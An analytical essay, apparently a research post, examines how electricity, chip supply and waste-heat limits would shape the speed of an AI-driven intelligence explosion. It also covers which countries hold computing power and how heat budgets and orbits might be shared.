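|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | none |
| Software and chip technology | 10¹⁸ | none |
| All three, with energy collected on Earth | 10²³ | 300,000-fold |
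| All three, with all the sun's energy | 10³² | 300 trillion-fold |

Of software, chip technology and chip production, only chip production needs more electricity. Better software gets more out of the same chips, and a more efficient chip can replace an older one without drawing more power, though it still has to be manufactured. In principle, then, 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth need no new power stations. Software's share is larger under more cautious assumptions. If chips remain CMOS and total electric power stays below 1 PW, chip technology adds about two orders of magnitude and chip production about four. The total then falls to 18, with two-thirds coming from software.

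Jacob Cannell infers that AI matching the brain would have little hardware improvement left. That makes a fast takeoff less likely, but the inference applies only to the chip technology loop. A brain could spend very little energy on each operation and still use its operations poorly. It also runs on only 20 watts, while a 100 MW data centre draws as much power as five million brains.

### The case that power would not slow a software takeoff

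Companies can run better software on machines they already own. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how fast AI could improve this way if the amount of computing stayed constant. They start with AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. From then on,

speed of software progress = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

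S is the level of the software, L is research labour, C is the computing available for experiments and a is a constant. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to computing. A value of λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves.

Since AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if λα is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the ratio λα/β is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λα were 0.3 and β 0.25, for example, each doubling would take about 3 percent less time than the last. In a case like that, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. They estimate that this jump would raise the pace to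 between 2 and 32 times the recent one, with a median of 8.

Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that they would produce ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers, mainly because nobody knows how far software is from its limits.

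The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold rise could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast. They would run on the same chips and electricity. A gas turbine ordered on the first day of such a takeoff would arrive years after the takeoff ended. Power would therefore affect the takeoff mainly by limiting how many machines were already running when it began.

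*Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people run on about 100 watts, so nothing fundamental prevents a general intelligence from doing the same. This shows that such efficiency is possible, but not how long engineers would need to match it.

Some of the expected speed-up may already have happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other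 companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

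### The case that computing would hold it back

Researchers in AI have to test their ideas, mostly by running computations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing that AI developers need for experiments, for running AI systems that do research, and for training the next model. A shortage of computing for any of these uses can weaken the software loop, and all three need chips and electricity.

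How much a shortage matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole process. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight,

research input = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

When C and L are both 1, the research input is 1. Infinite labour would raise it only to 2, so a company with unlimited AI researchers but no extra computing would only double its research. Davidson and Houlden's formula instead assumes that σ is exactly 1, so research keeps growing with labour, though less than proportionally.

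Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they examined how far the companies shifted from people towards computing. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing and a software explosion is plausible.

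The second version counts experiments near the scale of the leading models, which needed more computation as the models grew. It gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

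There is not enough data to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Later modelling has not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the stock of chips as constant but leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments.

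Anthropic's experience suggests that limited computing already slows research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the report in question, reasons backwards from METR's estimate. If better software alone doubled the pace of AI progress, Cotra argues, software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Experiments need computing as well as people, so labour must have sped up by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, raising the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. On these numbers, a roughly tenfold gain in labour produced only a twofold gain in progress.

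The same numbers are hard to reconcile with a σ as low as 0.5, which would cap the gain in software at twofold if computing stayed constant, but computing probably did not stay constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing. Allowing for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times the labour alone would speed up software progress 3.5-fold, while ten times as much of both would speed it up tenfold. Tadepalli infers Anthropic's behaviour from its incentives, whereas METR saw internal data. However, METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a rise in computing for experiments.

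If Tadepalli is right, power affects the speed of software progress as well as the number of chips. Suppose a company's research computing had been growing 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have, and then its power supply stopped expanding. Its computing would then grow only as fast as chip efficiency, which improves 1.4-fold a year. After three years the company would have 2.7 times its original research computing instead of nearly 16 times. By Tadepalli's formula, its software would then improve less than half as fast as it would with the same labour and the larger amount of computing.

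Diminishing returns could slow progress even with ample power. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay whose examples date from about 2022, argues that AI will level off near the sum of human knowledge. It cites the end of Moore's law, the limited supply of good text and the slowness of real-world experiments. It also compares AI software with sorting algorithms, which improved most within a few years in the 1950s and only slightly after that.

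Commenters replied that people learn from far less data than AI does, which means much better algorithms must exist. The author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest and found it puzzling that the brain runs on only about 12 watts. The essay is right that growth has to end, but that does not show at what level it will end. METR's findings count against its prediction that progress would slow quite soon. Its point about slow experiments is stronger, though it applies more to medicine or materials than to software, where extra computing can run many experiments at once.

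### How explosive growth ends

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes up what happens when such growth meets real limits. Many models of intelligence explosions use the equation

growth of ability = k × ability^r

If r is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that this relies on continuous improvement, whereas real AI improves in steps that each take time. He calls the time one trip round the feedback loop takes the generation time. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. If no generation could take less than a month, at most twelve would fit into a year, and ability would be finite at any given date, however much each one added. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

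Energy could impose each of the limits that Ord considers. One such limit is a plateau, where ability stops rising. A common equation for a plateau multiplies the growth rate by (1 − A/K), where A is the present level of ability and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10 percent slower than it would be with no ceiling. An intelligence explosion heading for a plateau set by the Earth's power supply would therefore show little sign of it until ability was within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

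Energy could also limit how fast AI grows. An AI industry that had exhausted its software and chip improvements could expand only as fast as its power supply. That would be about 1.8-fold a year at the recent pace of chip sales, or perhaps a doubling every year or faster if robots ran the whole economy. According to Ord, a cap on the percentage growth rate turns an accelerating curve into an ordinary exponential one.

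Ord considers the floor on generation time a particularly likely limit, and power contributes to that floor by affecting how long training runs take. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A 1 GW site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips could do about 7 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, so the run would take at least 17 days, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their peak rate. Halving that time would take a second gigawatt, chips twice as efficient, or software that needs half as many operations. Companies could use some of their software gains to shorten runs, but those gains would then do less to make the next model more capable.

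Ord expects progress in an explosion to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time can shrink no further, and finally level off. He adds that none of this makes the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster, a year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even if the curve kept its shape.

### The same power ceiling with slow and fast software

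To show when a power limit would matter, the table gives the time needed for a million-fold rise in effective compute with slow and fast software progress. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that their power grows 1.8-fold a year up to a limit of 300 GW, while chips become 1.4 times as efficient every year. In the slow case, software efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, the recent pace in Davidson and Houlden's model. In the fast case, each year brings eight years of progress at that pace, or about a 10,000-fold improvement, in line with their median initial speed-up.

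| Software progress | No power ceiling | Ceiling of 300 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.7 years | 7.7 years |
| Slow, and half as fast once power stops growing | 6.7 years | 10.2 years |
| Fast | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

Power reaches the ceiling after 3.9 years in every case. With slow software progress, AI has by then completed only 3.5 of the six orders of magnitude in the million-fold rise, and the rest has to come without any growth in power. If the lack of new computing also halves the pace of software research, the ceiling delays the full rise by three and a half years. With fast software progress, the rise is complete while AI data centres draw only 67 GW, and freezing power at 30 GW from the start would delay it by just a month.

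The fast case assumes that labour can substitute for experiments. If σ is well below 1, the eightfold speed-up would need far more computing than the calculation includes, and the slow rows would be more accurate. Disagreement about power and takeoff speed therefore comes mostly from different estimates of σ.

Raising the ceiling from 300 GW to a planetary limit of 100 TW reverses some of these conclusions. With slow software progress, AI's power use would take about 14 years to reach 100 TW, and software would still have about five of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of improvement left. Fast software progress, if it kept its pace, would use up all 12 in about three years, when AI would be drawing only about 175 GW. Power would matter little during those years, but afterwards AI could advance only through better chips and more power.

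### Physical limits and growth this century

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the obstacles to explosive economic growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They consider such growth about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. They judge it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would prevent it, because civilisation is too far from those limits.

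Forethought's main illustration is that the Earth could host 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers. That figure depends heavily on chips that do not exist. Running about 3 × 10³² FLOP per second would take about 11 TW at Forethought's Landauer-based efficiency. With the best CMOS chips, at around 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, it would take about 160 PW, nearly all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The conclusion still holds at CMOS efficiency, because 0.01% of those workers would still outnumber humanity a thousandfold.

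Erdil and Besiroglu are a little less sure about scarce land, energy and capital, and rate it only "unlikely" that these would block explosive growth. They start with a 40 percent chance that such a bottleneck would, based on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in economic history. They lower it after estimating that energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, a hundredfold rise in output takes about 18 years.

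Their energy estimate is based on incoming sunlight and leaves out waste heat, which is a tighter limit. If energy use rose in proportion to output, a hundredfold increase in output would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2 to 3°C, depending on how much of the energy was solar. Output could still grow 30 percent a year for about 13 years before the added heat was enough to eventually warm the Earth by 1°C, and for longer if output grew faster than energy use.

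## What the limits imply for who holds computing power

The United States used about 45 percent of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China about 25 percent and Europe about 15 percent. These shares follow from IEA projections. For example, the IEA expected US data centres to use 240 TWh (130 percent) more in 2030 than in 2024, which implies that they used about 185 TWh in 2024. The same projections put the 2030 shares at 45 percent for the United States, 29 percent for China and 12 percent for Europe. US data centres used about 540 kWh per American in 2024, compared with less than 1 kWh per person in Africa.

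AI chips are even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The rest of the world, including Europe and the Gulf states, has the remaining 18 percent. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters found a similar split, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Europe's publicly known major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic.

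Chinese companies own a little over 5 percent of AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling could therefore explain most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

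Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. Most of these companies rent out part of their chips, so ownership overstates how much they use. OpenAI, which rents almost all of its computing power, used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half. Those developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as factories make chips and utilities connect them to electricity.

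Few others could pay to compete with the largest technology companies. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that these companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and projects a 75 percent increase in 2026, to about $700 billion. At the IEA's cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that would pay for 14 to 17 GW of AI data centres.

### Spare power and scarce chips

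China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW. China's additions included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, which at the usual output of Chinese solar and wind farms would supply about 70 GW on average, compared with the 55 GW that all the world's data centres used that year. China's renewables now generate more electricity than the European Union consumes, according to Xinhua's *Renewables account for over 60 pct of China's power capacity in 2025* (2026).

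US developers plan to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, make up 28 percent of that. The planned solar and wind farms would supply about 15 GW on average. The European Union added about 65 GW of solar panels in 2025, which would supply less than 10 GW on average. The Gulf states' grids are much smaller. The United Arab Emirates uses only about 19 GW of electricity on average and has agreed with the United States to host an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 GW.

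In China, AI chips are scarcer than power, which keeps the country from catching up quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI sites, a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose 170 MW of computing equipment has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's planned Rubin sites would need about a seventh as much power for the same 8-bit computing. Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at Horinger's efficiency, all the AI chips in China would draw only about 4 GW, a small fraction of the power that the country's new solar and wind farms supply.

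China can therefore power inefficient chips, but it cannot get enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. For 2028, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

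The United States has the opposite problem. If it hosts 72 percent of the world's 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity, it has about 22 GW. Growth of 1.8-fold a year would add another 17 GW, slightly more than the average output of all the solar and wind farms planned for 2026, which must also supply other users. Chips are scarce there too, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

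Governments can control chips more easily than sunlight, because a handful of companies make the best ones. US policy has both tightened and loosened over the past year. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), House of Representatives records show that officials had approved more than 879,000 by May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". An H200 computes about as fast as an H100. If most of the approved chips are H200s or similar, delivering them all would add over 40 percent to China's AI computing power.

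A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts another route to computing power, in which Chinese companies rent US chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, said remote access should not let anyone get around restrictions on shipping the chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which would draw only about a megawatt, and linked data centres are counted together. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

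The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a US company. It restores the licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. A country with plenty of cheap electricity therefore still needs US permission to use it for AI computing with the best chips, and further permission to sell much of that computing to China.

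Chip supply will probably determine who holds computing power for the next few years. Electricity would matter more if China learned to mass-produce advanced chips and memory, because it could connect them to power faster than the United States, where the waits for turbines and grid connections last years. Huawei is pursuing vertically stacked circuits, but Epoch AI does not expect the first AI chip made this way until 2030.

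### Whether a permissive state could outgrow the others

Once chips and robots are plentiful, scarce power favours countries with spare generating capacity, open land and governments willing to let companies build. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that a fast-growing machine economy would move to countries that permit it. If the United States blocked construction that could make its people many times richer, the UAE could allow similar construction and raise its own income a hundredfold. He expects that seeing this, and the military power that might come with it, would push more restrictive countries to change their rules.

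The UAE could grow a good deal before running out of land for solar power. At Binder's 40 watts per square metre, covering the whole country in solar panels would supply about 3 TW, nearly as much electricity as the world uses now and about 160 times what the UAE uses. But the country produces about 0.5 percent of world output, so it would have to grow about 200-fold to match the rest of the world combined. If its electricity use grew in proportion, it would run out of land shortly before that. It could then build at sea or abroad, or use nuclear power.

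Local heat would be a problem much sooner. Panels on pale desert sand add about 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so the panels and the machines they power would add nearly 50 watts of heat per square metre across the country. That is more than ten times the waste heat per square metre in the Netherlands today. The whole planet would warm by less than a hundredth of a degree.

War is another risk. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

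Shulman's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that a small state could put pressure on other governments than as a forecast that it would become dominant. A state that hosted even a few percent of the world's industry would show others what they were giving up, and larger countries have far more land to offer.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A country that was not first to build AGI could then still be first to build a large industrial base with it. Authoritarian governments can overrule neighbours who object to a power line, and China's tenfold lead in new generating capacity is consistent with such an advantage. But China's electricity demand was also growing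 fast, while US demand was flat for decades. Many authoritarian countries build slowly, and xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, was running in four months. Willingness to permit construction seems to matter more than the type of government, though authoritarian leaders may find it easier to keep permitting it when the public objects.

### How growth rates decide between lock-in and catch-up

Davidson and Hadshar expect that if industry grows fast enough, the country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. The table can be used to test this at different growth rates. The second column gives the leader's share when two equal countries reach one shared limit, such as a cap on total waste heat, if both grow at the same rate and one starts a year earlier. In the last two columns, the rest of the world keeps growing at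 3 percent a year.

| Leader's growth | Leader's share of a common limit | Time for a country with 25% of world output to outgrow the rest | Time for a country with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 52% | 17 years | 81 years |
| Present-day solar farms, 0.48 a year | 62% | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| Best methods used so far, 1 to 2 a year | 73–88% | 7–14 months | 3–5.5 years |
| Doubling every 16 days | practically all | 25 days | 4 months |

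At 10 percent a year, a fast rate for a national economy today, a year's head start hardly matters and other countries have decades to respond. At a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, a large country could outgrow the rest within about a year, but only if the others did nothing. They could see the factories going up, and the leader would still need minerals and machinery from abroad. At a doubling every 16 days, the least certain of these rates, there would be no time for a treaty or a rival programme.

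Forethought suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 percent a year doubles in about 30 years, and in rich countries much of that growth comes from better technology. But an economy that doubled by copying its factories would have twice as many of the same machines, so its lead in technology would depend on how much of the extra output it spent on research. Having twice as many weapons would still be a serious advantage.

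Limits can instead help followers when they apply to each country separately, because a leader that reaches its ceiling has to slow down. The CMOS limit on transistors is the same everywhere, so a leader whose chips have reached it cannot improve them further, and a follower a year behind matches their efficiency a year later. Land limits work in much the same way, as long as nobody seizes land from others.

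A shared limit has the opposite effect. Any heat the leader adds leaves less room for a follower, so the follower could catch up only by pushing the planet past the limit or persuading the leader to cut back. A fast-growing leader might also use its military power to stop others from growing before either kind of limit mattered.

Sunlight is at least spread more evenly than chips. The last four rows of the table below are rounded from standard statistics.

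| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| All energy use | 16% | 27% | 57% |
| Land outside Antarctica | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

If land and sunlight became the scarce inputs, the countries that together have less than a fifth of AI computing today would have most of both. They would still have to buy the equipment, and China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. Land per person also varies widely between countries. Shulman points out that Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three.

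### Who may use how much of the heat limit

About 660 TW of new heat would warm the planet by 1°C. The country that releases the heat benefits from the energy, but the warming affects people everywhere. If the United States released all 660 TW, Americans would be about 4 percent of the people affected.

Climate treaties cover greenhouse gases but not waste heat, so no country has a heat quota. Shulman suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments could issue heat quotas or credits to states by population, roughly evenly, by past economic contribution, or by some mix of these. Sharing 660 TW equally among people would give each person about 80 kilowatts, over 30 times present average energy use. The United States would get 28 TW if quotas followed population and about 170 TW if they followed economic output. China would get about 110 TW either way. Shulman thinks such quotas could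 lead to a more even distribution of wealth, but quotas based on economic output would largely preserve the present distribution.

He also notes that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, outside any state's territory. This depends on whether one counts the waters within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of shore, where the law of the sea gives coastal states the right to control energy production. The high seas beyond them cover a little under half of the planet.

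The obvious model for sharing heat is the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. Governments have argued for decades about how to divide it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries' targets relative to their past emissions, which favoured those that had polluted most. Poorer countries argued for equal shares per person and for counting what each country had emitted since industrialisation. Under the Paris Agreement, governments avoided the question by letting every country set its own target.

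A heat budget differs from a carbon budget because heat escapes to space, whereas much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. The heat limit applies to power, so people could use the full amount every year without exhausting it. Past waste heat has mostly left the planet, so countries' past use would matter little in an argument over shares. A country that exceeded its share could undo most of the damage by switching machines off, though the oceans would take decades to cool. Part of the harm would also fall on that country, since waste heat warms the region around its source most.

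The heat from fuels would be fairly easy to measure because governments already collect energy statistics. The heat that solar panels add would be harder to measure because it depends on the ground they cover. A fair rule would charge a solar farm on grassland less than one on pale sand, and much less than a nuclear plant that supplied the same amount of electricity.

Countries could also make room for more heat by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Lowering the amount in the air by about 1.2 billion tonnes would offset 1 TW of continuous heat. Countries would probably have to remove about twice that, because the oceans release some carbon dioxide as the air loses it. Offsetting 100 TW would then require removing about 240 billion tonnes, or about six years of present emissions. The removal would need to happen only once, and the heat could continue for as long as the gas stayed out of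 the air. A shared temperature limit would let countries trade carbon removal for permission to release heat.

The main difficulty is timing, because the Kyoto Protocol took just over seven years to come into force, while an economy growing at a rate of 1 to 2 a year could use up the whole heat budget in two to three and a half years. Shulman makes the same point about tracking AI chips. Governments that want the option of regulating the chips would have to negotiate treaties and set up monitoring years before they needed them.

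### Claims on orbit

Moving computers into space would ease the heat limit only in high orbits, and it would raise the same question of who may use how much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but leaves them free to use it. National regulators license satellites, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates their radio frequencies, mostly giving priority to whoever files first. One US licence allows SpaceX up to a million AI satellites.

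The dawn–dusk orbits that suit solar-powered computers occupy a narrow band. It has room for terawatts of computing, far more than anyone could fill in the next decade. But if launches grew as fast as an industrial explosion implies, the first companies to arrive could take much of the band before most countries had rockets.

Geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, is a precedent for sharing space among countries. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of it above their territory, and other governments rejected the claim. But in the 1980s the ITU's members reserved some positions and frequencies there for every country, including those with no satellites. Low orbits have no such reserve. Shulman suggests going further and giving each state, or each person, a share of the wealth that comes from space. Even a small share might make people very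 rich by present standards.
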